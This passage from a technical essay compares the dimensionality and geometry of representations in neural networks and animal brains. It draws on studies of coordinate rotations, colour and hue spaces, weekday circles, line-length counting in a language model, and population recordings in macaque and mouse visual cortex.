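and the estimate rises to about 49. The layer computed the new components from information it already had, so the true dimension has not increased.

Adding components in many directions also spreads the variance over more axes, which raises the entropy that Schulte and Rügamer calculated for the classifiers. With four axes, the entropy is 0.17 if one holds 97% of the variance and the others hold 1% each, and 1.39 if each holds 25%. Raising e to these powers gives about 1.2 and 4, which can be read as the effective number of axes.

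In all three models, the entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell later, closely following the Gride estimate. Unlike an intrinsic dimension, the entropy does not require the states to lie on a manifold, and it is well defined for a finite set of points. But two measures can rise and fall together without measuring the same thing, as the results for image classifiers showed. Shuffled text offers a good test of whether the spread of variance produces the peak. If it does, the entropy should also stay low when the tokens are in random order.

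### Rotating the coordinates without changing the model

Some counts change even when nothing about the model's behaviour does. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, rotated the space of hidden states in five small language models and adjusted the weights to compensate. If a layer computes xW from a state x, the rotated state xR needs the weights RᵀW, because

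(xR)(RᵀW) = xW.

The activity of individual units changes, but the model's output does not. Karasan confirmed on test prompts that the models chose the same tokens as before.

The count comes from parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components reflect more than chance. Karasan applied it to the tokens of one passage at a time, up to 192 of them. The method shuffles each unit's values across the tokens separately, which preserves each unit's variance but breaks the correlations between units. After 50 shuffles, it goes through the real components from largest to smallest. It keeps each component whose variance exceeds that of the same-ranked component in 95% of the shuffles, and stops at the first that fails.

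A case with two units shows how rotation can change the count. Suppose all the variation is in unit 1 and unit 2 is constant. Shuffling unit 1 leaves its variance unchanged, so the real component never exceeds the shuffled one and the count is 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each unit has half the variance and the two are perfectly correlated. Shuffling now breaks the correlation, so with enough tokens the largest shuffled component has little more than half the total variance, while the real one still has all of it. The count becomes 1, although the rotation has not changed the shape formed by the points.

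Karasan made 75 comparisons, using five rotations of each model and three collections of questions and passages. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of passages. The median count was 39 components, and it typically changed by 2 and at most by 12. Without rotation, repeating the analysis with different random shuffles changed only 6% of the counts in the median case. In a control that left out one preprocessing step, rotation left the variances along the principal axes unchanged, apart from rounding error, but still changed 1,141 of 1,200 counts. The rotation must therefore have changed the counts by changing the shuffled data.

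The rotated model gives the same response to every input as the original, so it distinguishes the same inputs. A count that differs between the two models partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates and is a poor guide to how many ways the system can tell inputs apart.

Rotation does not affect TwoNN, Gride, the participation ratio or the entropy, but Karasan notes that some networks also allow compensating changes of scale. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying a unit's activity by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. If two uncorrelated units have equal variance, rescaling one of them in this way lowers their participation ratio from 2 to about 1.02.

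Sparseness, which HOT-4 requires, also depends on the choice of coordinates. A rotation can turn a code in which few units are active at a time into one in which nearly all are, without changing the model's outputs. Anyone who treats sparse coding as evidence of a quality space therefore needs a reason to measure sparseness in individual units rather than along other axes.

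## Colours, days and counts inside networks

The texts and photographs in these experiments vary in many ways at once, so we can learn little from the estimates about any one family of qualities. Psychologists who build a colour space vary only colour. Some researchers have similarly varied one thing at a time in networks' inputs, using colour patches, colour words, days of the week or character counts, and studied the shape the activation vectors form.

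### Three numbers in, at most three dimensions out

A digital image stores three numbers for each pixel, the amounts of red, green and blue (R, G and B). An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, but if the image is a uniform patch, these are the same R, G and B repeated 50,176 times.

The activation vector h of any layer is then a function of R, G and B. If the patch changes slightly, the vector changes by approximately

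Δh ≈ ΔR · ∂h/∂R + ΔG · ∂h/∂G + ΔB · ∂h/∂B.

Every small change in h is a combination of the same three vectors, so the activations can change in at most three independent directions, however many units the layer has. The Lipschitz theorem gives the same limit for networks with ReLU, which has no derivative at zero.

A camera reduces light to three numbers before the network receives anything, so an intrinsic dimension of 3 for colour patches would reflect the image format rather than anything the network had learned. Even a network with random weights could produce it. In people, by contrast, the number is a finding about the eye. A dimension below 3 would be more informative, since it would mean that the network had merged colours that differ in the image.

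The limit applies only to the intrinsic dimension, because bending can still raise the linear dimension. The limit is lower if the patches vary in fewer ways. It stays at 3 for pictures of a painted sphere under fixed lighting, because the paint's colour determines every pixel.

Uniform patches would make a good test for estimators such as TwoNN, because an estimate well above 3 would have to be an error.

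Kotani and Ng (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision in the Human Brain*, simulated colour vision using hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of wavelength rather than three numbers per pixel. A simulated retina sampled the images with one to four types of cone, and a model of the visual cortex learned to predict how the retina's signals would change as the eye drifted. The model represented each colour as a vector with many coordinates. Kotani and Ng then ran Maxwell's matching experiment on the whole system and counted how many primaries it needed to match colours.

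With one to four types of cone, the colour dimension equalled the number of types. With three types but no learning, it was one. The number of cone types set the maximum, but the system reached it only after learning which signals came from which type of cone.

### How vision models arrange colours

Every network that takes ordinary colour images has the same limit of three dimensions for colour, so researchers have mostly compared how networks arrange colours within those dimensions.

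Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) studied small colour differences, as Rosenthal recommends, in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* They chose 18 reference colours at a fixed luminance. For each one, they used a standard colour-difference formula to draw the surrounding region of colours that people cannot reliably tell from it. They made 250 patches inside each region and 250 outside it, and measured how similar each patch was to the reference in 50 image encoders. Because a network has no threshold of its own, they treated the 250 most similar patches as its version of the human region. Their score was the number of patches in both regions divided by the number in at least one.

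The best encoder scored about 0.22, and Ehab and colleagues conclude that current training does not produce human-like thresholds. But picking 250 of the 500 patches at random would put about 125 in both regions and 375 in at least one, for a score of 0.33. An encoder that placed similar colours close together should do better than that, so the scores may not have been calculated as described. They are weak evidence until someone explains the discrepancy. The similarity maps are easier to interpret. In every encoder, similarity fell faster in some directions than in others, and these directions changed with hue, as they do in people.

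*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared 11 encoders with the way people name colours, using 330 Munsell chips shown as flat patches and as shaded spheres. The human reference was a model, based on a survey of 2,496 people, that describes each colour by how well it fits 86 overlapping categories. All 86 values depend only on hue, saturation and intensity, so the description has an intrinsic dimension of at most 3.

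The two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, agreed best with the human reference. On the spheres, their similarities had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the reference, compared with at most 0.58 for the other encoders. When Igali and Shamoi removed the part that ordinary colour distance could explain, the gap widened to about 0.47 against 0.28. All the encoders had some of this structure in their early layers, but only the masked autoencoders kept it to the output. Igali and Shamoi suggest that a network has to preserve colour to rebuild pixels, though the encoders also differed in their training data and size.

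The models that best match human data differ between tests. According to Ehab and colleagues, Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with human similarity judgements of 93 colours and found close agreement only for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. In the naming comparison, CLIP models did no better than several encoders trained without captions. These results need not conflict, because similarity judgements and colour names are different kinds of human data. They also show that networks with the same upper limit on dimension can arrange colours quite differently.

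In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) varied only hue. They studied Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, models that answer questions about images, at a point where the activation vectors have 3,584 to 4,096 coordinates. For each of 100 hues around a colour wheel, they averaged the vectors for images of a shape of that hue in different positions. They then subtracted the overall average and rescaled the result to length 1.

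The 100 vectors formed a closed loop, as expected for a quantity set by one angle. The loop was uneven, with the hues that English speakers call green packed close together. Its shape was nearly the same in all three models, whose similarity tables correlated with one another at 0.93 to 0.98.

Vectors obtained in the same way for six basic colours also affected what the models reported. When Savietto and colleagues replaced the "red" component of Qwen's activations with "blue", the model described a red rose as blue. Across 300 such substitutions in real photographs, each model named the new colour 85% to 96% of the time. When the models had to pick the colour most similar to a target, similarities between hue vectors predicted the models' confidence better than distance on the colour wheel did (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, against 0.60 to 0.66).

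### Colour words

The three-number limit does not apply to text. A word such as "turquoise" is not a point on a continuous scale. Hex colour codes do encode red, green and blue, but as strings of characters. The codes 7FFFFF and 80FFFF differ by the smallest possible step in red, but their first two characters are both different, so a language model's representations of them need not be close together.

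In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether models trained only on text arrange colour words as people arrange colours. They compared the arrangements in the older language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with CIELAB, a colour space with axes for lightness, red–green and yellow–blue. CIELAB is designed so that distances roughly match perceived differences.

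One test compared the similarities among 18 common colour words with the distances among the corresponding colours. When the words appeared in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached modest but statistically significant rank correlations of about 0.25.

The other test used the 330 Munsell chips. Abdou and colleagues gave each chip a vector by averaging the models' vectors for the words people had used to name it, weighted by how often they used each word. They fitted a linear map from these vectors to the chips' CIELAB coordinates. About 10 dimensions of the vectors explained roughly 40% of the variance in the coordinates, and 30 to 40 explained about 70%, nearly as much as the full vectors.

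In these models, every colour chip's vector is a weighted average of the same 18 word vectors, so all 330 vectors fit in a flat space with at most 17 axes, and their intrinsic dimension cannot exceed 17 either. Abdou and colleagues' figure of 30 to 40 is instead a count of the individual coordinates with the largest weights in the map. A linear map to three numbers depends on only three directions in the whole space, but each direction can involve dozens of coordinates. Rotating the space, as Karasan did, could change the count without changing the model's behaviour.

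The good fit is also partly due to the naming data. Even if the 18 words had random vectors unrelated to their meanings, a linear map could still recover how often people had called a chip "green" or "blue", and those proportions would predict its colour fairly well. Abdou and colleagues compared their results with a control in which they shuffled the chips' coordinates, but shuffling also breaks the link between names and colours, so it does not rule out this explanation. Simple counts of which words occur together did almost as well as the language models, explaining 0.70 to 0.72 more of the variance than the control, while the models' best results were around 0.75 to 0.78. The comparison of the 18 words avoids the problem with the naming data, and it shows weaker agreement.

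*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses perceptual colour space as a reference for measuring the colour representations that language alone produces, since there is no reason to expect text-only models to match human vision. Poor agreement between the two would therefore not necessarily be a failure.

### Matching colours without labels

A researcher can also ask a model to rate how similar stimuli, such as colours, are and compare its ratings with people's. Marjieh and colleagues did this for six sensory modalities. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) note in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* that the correlations reached 0.8 for a set of 23 colours.

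Such a correlation compares the rating for a pair of colours, like red and orange, in one table with the rating for the same pair in the other. It can be high even if the tables agree only roughly, for example because reds are rated as unlike blues in both. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran a harder test. They removed the colour names from both tables and tried to match the colours using only the ratings.

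They used 93 colours. The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received pairs of hex codes and rated each pair five times. To match two tables of dissimilarities D and D′, a computer looked for the weights Γ that minimise

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where Γᵢₖ is the strength with which colour i in one table is paired with colour k in the other, and the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. The total is small if the dissimilarity of any two colours is close to the dissimilarity of their partners. Only afterwards did Kawakita and colleagues look at the names and count how many colours had been paired with themselves.

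| Comparison | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People with typical colour vision and GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| People with typical colour vision and GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| People with typical colour vision and RGB distance | 0.60 | 5.38% |
| People with typical colour vision and CIELAB distance | 0.71 | 4.30% |
| People with typical and with red–green deficient vision | 0.57 | 7.53% |
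| People with red–green deficient vision and GPT-4 | 0.67 | 1.08% |

GPT-4 matched 85 of the 93 colours with typical observers but only one with colour-blind observers, although the correlations were 0.77 and 0.67 respectively. One match in 93 (1.08%) is the chance level. CIELAB correlated more strongly with typical observers than GPT-3.5 did, but it matched fewer colours.

A simple calculation shows how a correlation can hide a missing dimension. Suppose colours vary equally and independently along three axes, and one observer cannot see differences along one of them. The squared distance between two colours is the sum of three independent contributions for the typical observer, and of two of the same contributions for the other. The correlation between the squared distances is then

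2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

The correlation looks high even though the second space has lost a dimension. Not everyone with red–green colour blindness loses a dimension, but the example shows why two spaces can differ substantially in structure despite a correlation of 0.67.

A low matching rate is harder to interpret than a high one. If 12 hues are evenly spaced on a perfect circle and compared with an exact copy of themselves, turning the copy by one step fits the distances perfectly but pairs every hue with the wrong partner. Rotations and reflections give 24 perfect fits, and only one pairs all the hues correctly. Label-free matching therefore depends on irregularities in a space, such as a region where colours are unusually crowded. A match of 91.4% is strong evidence that GPT-4's ratings share those irregularities with people's, while a match near chance could result from a small difference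 between two nearly symmetrical spaces.

Kawakita and colleagues could examine only GPT-4's ratings, not its activations. The model's internal arrangement of colours might match those ratings, or the model might have worked out human-like answers from what people have written about colour. A version of GPT-4 that received coloured patches instead of colour codes matched people slightly less well.

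### Days and months in a plane

For days and months, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) examined the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B directly in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. They then grouped directions that pointed in similar ways and plotted the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In both models, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group's plot, and the months did the same in another's.

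Like the hue circle, each of these circles has a linear dimension of 2. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation can split it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, whereas latitude and longitude might be separable. Their experiments indicate that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to solve problems such as finding the day two days after Monday.

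Hue varies continuously, but there are only seven days, so giving the weekday circle an intrinsic dimension of 1 assumes that the positions between Monday and Tuesday also represent something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this. Adding a time of day moved the representation slightly, towards the previous day for early times and towards the next day for late ones.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the assumption in three language models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a smooth ring through the average activation for each day and moved the model's state around it at a constant speed in layer 2. The model's later activations and predictions barely moved near each day but changed quickly between days. A tiny push had the least effect at seven places, one for each day. When they moved the state in layer 28, close to the output, the predictions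 changed more smoothly.

They also looked for anything that might lie between the days on the ring. In sentences such as "It was 9 am on Monday", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, the time of day rotated the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", rotated it by about as much as the time of day did. Pushing the state around the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but pushing it along a direction outside the ring that separates early times from late ones changed the prediction by one to two hours. In nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters with gaps between them.

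The seven days are better described as separate states arranged in a circle. Their arrangement has a linear dimension of 2, but seven isolated points have an intrinsic dimension of zero. The evidence for a continuous curve is stronger for the hue loop in the vision models, because Savietto and colleagues sampled it at 100 positions and could have sampled any hue in between.

### Why bend a curve through extra dimensions

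A circle in a plane has plenty of room for seven days. If the radius is 1 and the points are evenly spaced, neighbouring days are about 0.87 apart, but neighbours among twelve months are about 0.52 apart and among a hundred hues only 0.063. Values as close as the hues are easy to confuse because other information carried by the same units acts like noise. A larger circle would separate them but require larger activations.

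Bending the loop into more dimensions separates neighbours without making the activations larger. Take the bent hue loop again, with coordinates cos kθ and sin kθ, each divided by √m, for every whole number k from 1 to m. All its points are at distance 1 from the centre. The similarity between two points that differ by an angle Δ is

g(Δ) = (1/m) Σ cos kΔ,

and the squared distance between them is 2 − 2g(Δ). For small Δ, cos kΔ is about 1 − k²Δ²/2, which gives

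distance² ≈ Δ² · (1² + 2² + … + m²)/m = Δ² · (m + 1)(2m + 1)/6.

With m = 1, the ordinary circle, the distance is about Δ. With m = 5, the linear dimension rises from 2 to 10 and the distance is √11 times as large, about 3.3Δ, so the hundred hues are 0.21 apart instead of 0.063. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects every direction, someone using the activations to decide between two neighbouring hues would be wrong about 38% of the time on the plain circle and 15% on the bent loop.

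Bending keeps the values in order. Near any point, distance is proportional to Δ, so small steps along the loop still measure differences in hue, much as just-noticeable differences do in people. Modell and colleagues' (2025) theory relates the geometry of activations to the structure of the feature they represent. According to Savietto and colleagues, Modell and colleagues suggest that a representation can capture how far apart two values are only if similarity falls steadily over short distances.

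On the plain circle, similarity falls all the way to the opposite side, but on the loop with m = 5 it reaches zero at 30 degrees, becomes negative, and is slightly positive again between 72 and 90 degrees. Savietto and colleagues found ripples of this kind in the vision models, where similarity between hues fell steadily up to a difference of about 90 degrees, then reached a minimum and rose again. If similarity depended only on the difference in hue, a flat circle could not produce this pattern, so the hue loop probably needs more than two axes. The argument is approximate because the hues are unevenly spaced.

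Savietto and colleagues compare these ripples with a pattern that Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), in a language model's representation of counts. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. It represents this running total along a curve that Gurnee and colleagues describe as low-dimensional. One number specifies a position on the curve, so its intrinsic dimension is at most 1. A curve that bends needs at least two straight axes to contain it, and ripples in the similarities would suggest that it needs more.

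Families of sparse features divide this curve into sections, much as place cells (neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place) divide up a room. This code is sparse and smooth, as HOT-4 requires. But a character count is not obviously a mental quality, so sparse and smooth coding cannot be enough to identify a quality space.

The extra directions are also useful for calculation. Attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, twist the count curves to estimate how far away the end of the line is. The model then arranges its estimates at right angles to one another. Suppose the space left on the line, s, lies along one axis and the length of the next word, w, along a perpendicular one. The word fits if s is at least w, so the line s = w separates the cases where the model should continue from those where it should start a new line, and a single weighted sum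 of the activations can distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the activations and confirmed that the model uses this mechanism. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

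## Brains and networks shown the same photographs

Brains also have few dimensions of quality but many dimensions of activity. Neuroscientists record many neurons while an animal looks at pictures, and for each picture they list how strongly each neuron responds. Each list corresponds to a network's activation vector, so the same estimators work on these lists. When the pictures differ only in colour, two or three dimensions capture most of the structure in the responses. For large sets of photographs, estimates range from about 40 to 150 dimensions, depending on how many neurons and photographs the researchers include.

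### Objects in the monkey's temporal cortex

In *Dimensionality of Object Representations in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2014) analysed the responses of 674 neurons in two macaques to 806 colour photographs of faces, animals, fruit, trees and artefacts. The neurons were in the anterior inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. The responses to each photograph defined a point with 674 coordinates, one for each neuron.

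A first estimate of the dimension, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, was 40. A second method, a variant of parallel analysis, found 52 axes with more variance than in shuffled data. These axes accounted for 59% of the total variance. Both estimates of the dimension depend on the choice of units, and rescaling each photograph's response vector to the same length raised them to 53 and 63.

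The number of axes also grew with the amount of data, because new photographs contain new features and new neurons respond to features that the others ignore. To estimate where this growth would stop, Lehky and colleagues repeated the count on random subsets of the neurons and photographs, averaging the results from 20,000 subsets of each size. For each number of photographs, they fitted a curve to the counts as neurons were added and recorded the level at which it flattened. They then fitted a similar curve to those levels as the number of photographs increased, and took its final level as the estimate for unlimited neurons and photographs. They used two formulas for the curves and fitted each in both orders, neurons first or photographs first. The four estimates were 80, 87, 97 and 105, and they report an average of 93 with a standard deviation of 11.

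That 11 measures only how much the four fits disagree. All four assume that the growth stops, and Lehky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the curve levels off or keeps rising forever. They expect a limit because the retina has a finite number of noisy light receptors, and later stages of vision cannot create dimensions that the retina lacks. This argument resembles Clark's about lost information. Strictly, it limits the intrinsic dimension.

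Lehky and colleagues' figure of 93 is a linear dimension because it counts straight axes, although they call it an intrinsic dimension. As they point out, a surface of 82 dimensions could fold so that it fills 93. The figure of 40 is closer to an intrinsic dimension. However, 806 points are very few for a space of that size, and estimates from so few points are usually too low.

Applying the same extrapolation to the photographs' pixels gave about 507 dimensions. Lehky and colleagues conclude that this part of the cortex discards most of the ways the images differ, much as an eye with two types of cone discards one dimension of colour. They expected colour to account for perhaps three of the cortex's dimensions.

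A space of about 100 dimensions is compatible with the great variety of individual neurons in this area. If each neuron responded to its own combination of five features out of 100, there would be about 75 million possible combinations. (Lehky and colleagues give 9 billion, which counts the same five features again for every order in which they can be listed.)

### A power law in the mouse's visual cortex

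Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake mice viewing natural images. The variance of the neurons' responses along the nth principal axis was roughly proportional to 1/n. Natural images also follow a power law, but the neurons' power law persisted after the researchers filtered the images to remove the images' power law.

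Variances that fall like this have no natural cut-off. If the law held exactly over 2,800 axes, the participation ratio would be 44, but it would take about 1,200 axes to reach 90% of the variance. Over 28,000 axes, the participation ratio would be 71, and reaching 90% would take about 9,500 axes. A single linear dimension therefore gives little information about such a code unless the measure and sample size are also given.

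Stringer and colleagues also proved that the variance cannot fall much more slowly than this if the code is smooth. In a smooth code, a tiny change to a picture causes only a tiny change in the activity. A rough version of the argument runs as follows. Suppose that the pictures vary in d independent ways and that the variance along axis n is n^(−α). As the picture changes, the activity along each axis rises and falls like a wave, as cos kθ does around the hue loop. The number of different waves with frequencies up to k grows as k^d, so the nth wave has a frequency of about n^(1/d). Faster waves respond more to small changes. If the picture changes by a small amount Δ, the activity along axis n changes by a squared distance of about Δ² · n^(2/d) · n^(−α). Over all the axes,

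distance² ≈ Δ² · Σ n^(2/d − α).

This sum stays finite, however many axes there are, only if α − 2/d is greater than 1. So a smooth code needs

α > 1 + 2/d.

For pictures that vary in four ways, the exponent must exceed 1.5. If it were 1, the sum would be Σ 1/√n, which grows from about 200 for 10,000 axes to about 2,000 for a million, and the smallest differences between pictures would dominate the activity. The bound falls to 1.02 for pictures that vary in 100 ways and 1.002 for those that vary in 1,000. Photographs vary in so many ways that their bound is practically 1, close to the exponent in the mice. Stringer and colleagues tested the theory with simplified images that varied in only a few dimensions and found larger exponents, as the theory predicts.

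The bound also limits how a smooth code can represent a single family of qualities. Hue has a d of 1, so its exponent must exceed 3. If the variance of a hue loop followed a power law exactly, with two equal axes for each frequency, the first two axes would hold 83% of the variance even at an exponent of 3. The participation ratio would then be only about 2.8, although the loop might extend slightly along thousands of axes. The bound applies to how fast the variance eventually falls, so it still allows a loop with, for example, ten equal axes and no others.

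Researchers disagree about why the exponent in the mouse is close to the bound. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, analysed Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the activity identifies the stimulus. They proved that a large population of neurons can encode stimuli reliably even when its code is not smooth. On their account, the power law is the best compromise between using little energy and coding efficiently. Their work does not contradict the mathematical bound, but it weakens the case that the cortex needs a smooth code to protect against noise.

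Some evidence suggests that the same law holds in other species. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques, but from only 166 neurons, and cautions that the estimate may not have converged. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* points out that noisy responses cause serious statistical problems for any such estimate, especially when there are more neurons than trials.

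### One brain area, several answers

A slowly falling variance could come from a surface of low intrinsic dimension that bends through many axes. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* tested this with a nonlinear estimator on the mouse recordings. For 2,800 images, the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 150, close to the participation ratio, so the responses seem to fill a fairly flat, high-dimensional region. An exact 1/n law would give a participation ratio of only 44, so the law cannot describe all the variance in that analysis, some of which may be noise.

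For a random subset of 32 of the images, the estimate dropped to about 15. Any 32 points span at most 31 linear dimensions, so the estimate had to be low.

In *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024) examined recordings from V1 made while mice saw stimuli rotated to many closely spaced angles. The activity formed a closed loop that encoded the angle, so its intrinsic dimension was 1. The dimension measured in mouse V1 can be 1 when the stimuli vary in one way and about 150 when they vary in a great many.

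### Colour alone

Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, studied the V4 complex, a region about halfway along the visual pathway. Brain scans of two macaques had revealed "globs", millimetre-sized patches in this region that respond strongly to colour. Bohon and colleagues analysed 300 cells inside the globs and 181 cells in the areas between globs. For each cell, they kept a bar's shape and position fixed and varied only its colour, using 45 colours at each of three luminances, 135 in total.

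Two colours counted as dissimilar if the patterns of activity they produced had a low correlation. When MDS was applied to these dissimilarities, the stress dropped at two dimensions and declined only gradually after that. The map for the glob cells was a colour circle, with blue next to cyan, then green, yellow, orange, red and purple. With a third axis, the three luminances separated into three rings, each with a full range of hues.

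The 300 coordinates reduce to two or three, similar to human colour space. A small number was likely because only hue and luminance varied systematically in the stimuli. The linear dimension could still have been higher, because most glob cells responded to a fairly narrow range of hues. The median width was 84 to 104 degrees of the colour circle, compared with 180 for a cell that simply adds and subtracts cone signals. Narrow tuning bends the hue loop into extra dimensions, which may be one reason the stress kept falling slowly beyond two dimensions. Noise would have a similar effect.

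Bohon and colleagues also compared the cells' dissimilarities with differences in hue angle in CIELUV, a colour space designed to be perceptually uniform. The correlations were 0.68 to 0.72 for the glob cells and 0.43 to 0.56 for the cells between the globs. They were higher, at 0.83 to 0.96, for simulated cells from the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex. The simulation used smooth tuning curves defined on the same hue angles, which favours a close match. Even so, the correlation alone cannot show that perceptual colour space first appears in the V4 complex. The glob cells' narrow tuning and nearly even coverage of the hues are better evidence that they transform the signals they receive.

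### Which networks predict the brain best

Some networks predict brain activity better than others, and researchers have asked whether dimension explains the difference. The results of two large comparisons seem to contradict each other.

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) examined 568 layers of convolutional networks, mostly ResNets. To measure a layer's dimension, they showed the network 10,000 photographs, averaged each of the layer's features over all positions in the image and calculated the participation ratio. They also used each layer to predict the responses of 168 recording sites in macaque inferotemporal cortex to 3,200 images of objects on natural backgrounds. For each site, they fitted a weighted sum of the layer's features to the responses to some of the images and tested its predictions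 on the rest.

Layers with a higher linear dimension predicted brain responses better. This relation also held among copies of a single layer from differently trained networks, so neither depth nor the number of units can explain it. It held within groups of untrained networks, networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. Human brain scans gave a similar result for an area involved in object recognition. The relation was weaker in most earlier areas and absent in monkey V1, where the stimuli were simple textures.

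Elmoznino and Bonner use a simulation to explain why high-dimensional networks predict the brain better. A layer with more dimensions is more likely to include those that the brain uses, and the regression can give the others little or no weight. High-dimensional networks would have this advantage even if the brain's own code were low-dimensional, so the result does not show the dimension of the cortex. They also caution against comparing dimension across very different architectures. An earlier comparison of varied networks had found no correlation between a network's dimension and how well it predicted the brain.

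Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found that models with lower local intrinsic dimension better predicted people's brain responses to natural scenes. The brain data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen linked to neural activity. The models were mainly ConvNeXts, a more recent family of convolutional networks. The researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension around each image's activation vector by maximum likelihood, usually from its 100 nearest neighbours, and averaged the estimates. Models with lower averages also classified photographs more accurately and resembled the best classifier more closely. Larger models and models trained on more data had lower local dimensions.

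The two findings are compatible because the participation ratio depends on the spread of all the images, while the local estimate depends on how each image differs from its neighbours. Suppose two networks process photographs of 100 kinds of object. Network A places the 100 kinds equally far apart, which takes 99 axes, and photographs of the same kind vary slightly in five other ways. Network B puts the kinds into ten groups that are equally far apart, which takes nine axes, and the photographs within each group vary slightly in 30 other ways. Because these variations are small, the participation ratio is about 99 for A and 9 for B. With enough photographs of each kind, the local intrinsic dimension is 5 for A and 30 for B. Network A has both the higher linear dimension and the lower local one, so both findings suggest it would predict the brain better.

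Yu and colleagues' results at larger scales fit this explanation. The correlations weakened as they included more neighbours, and in some analyses changed sign. A large neighbourhood takes in several clusters, so the estimate depends more on how the clusters are arranged. The correlations also weakened when they used 1,000 images chosen at random instead of an image's 1,000 nearest neighbours.

The studies also differ in that Yu and colleagues reduced every model to its 300 largest principal components before predicting brain activity, which removes some of the advantage of having many axes. Part of their evidence is only loosely "local", because when they compared different architectures they chose the neighbourhood size that had worked best for each measure, which was 1,000 neighbours for brain prediction. In their appendix, they describe the correlations between dimension and brain prediction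 in individual people as positive, which contradicts the negative relation in the main text. Calculating both kinds of dimension for the same networks and testing them against the same recordings would show whether the best models combine well-separated clusters with little variation inside them.

### Dimensions that networks share with people

A network can predict brain responses well even if most of its dimensions have no counterpart in the brain. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, examined more than 200,000 principal components from many layers of several dozen networks. Using responses to 872 photographs, they scored how well other networks' activations predicted each component and, separately, how well fMRI responses from eight people predicted it.

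Most components scored near zero both on how widely networks shared them and on how well they matched the brain. A small subset scored high on both, whether the networks differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training task. Hardly any components matched the brain but were specific to one kind of network. Untrained networks also shared components, but these matched the brain much less well. In a late layer of the trained networks, the 100 most widely shared components grouped photographs by subject, such as people, animals, food and sports, while the 100 least shared did not.

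Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its ten or five most widely shared components and compared it with the brain using the standard method of correlating the dissimilarities between images in the two systems. The trained networks' scores did not fall, and on average rose slightly. This type of comparison therefore depends on very few dimensions and is almost useless for estimating how many the network or the brain has in total. The regression that Elmoznino and Bonner used can also draw on directions with little variance, so extra dimensions are more likely to improve its results.

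People share far more than ten visual dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that human fMRI data follow a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that different people share this pattern. A few components with large, widely shared variance determine a similarity score, but many smaller ones can still carry information about the images.

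### Along the visual pathway

Brains and networks also differ in how dimension changes across stages. In 2025, *Dimensionality Mismatch Between Brains and Artificial Neural Networks* compared linear and nonlinear estimates for human fMRI data and for networks shown natural images. Both estimates rose along the human ventral stream, the pathway that supports object recognition. In most networks the linear estimate also rose, but only when the researchers pooled each feature over the image. The nonlinear estimate fell sharply in the later layers, as dimension does late in the layer profiles of image classifiers. The researchers suggest that these layers compress images too much to support generalisation as flexible as people's.

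This can be true even though Yu and colleagues found that networks with a lower local dimension predict the brain better. Good prediction requires only that a weighted sum of the network's features follows the brain's responses. The network's points need not have the same shape or dimension as the brain's, so a network can predict the brain better than other networks do and still have a much more compressed representation than the brain's.

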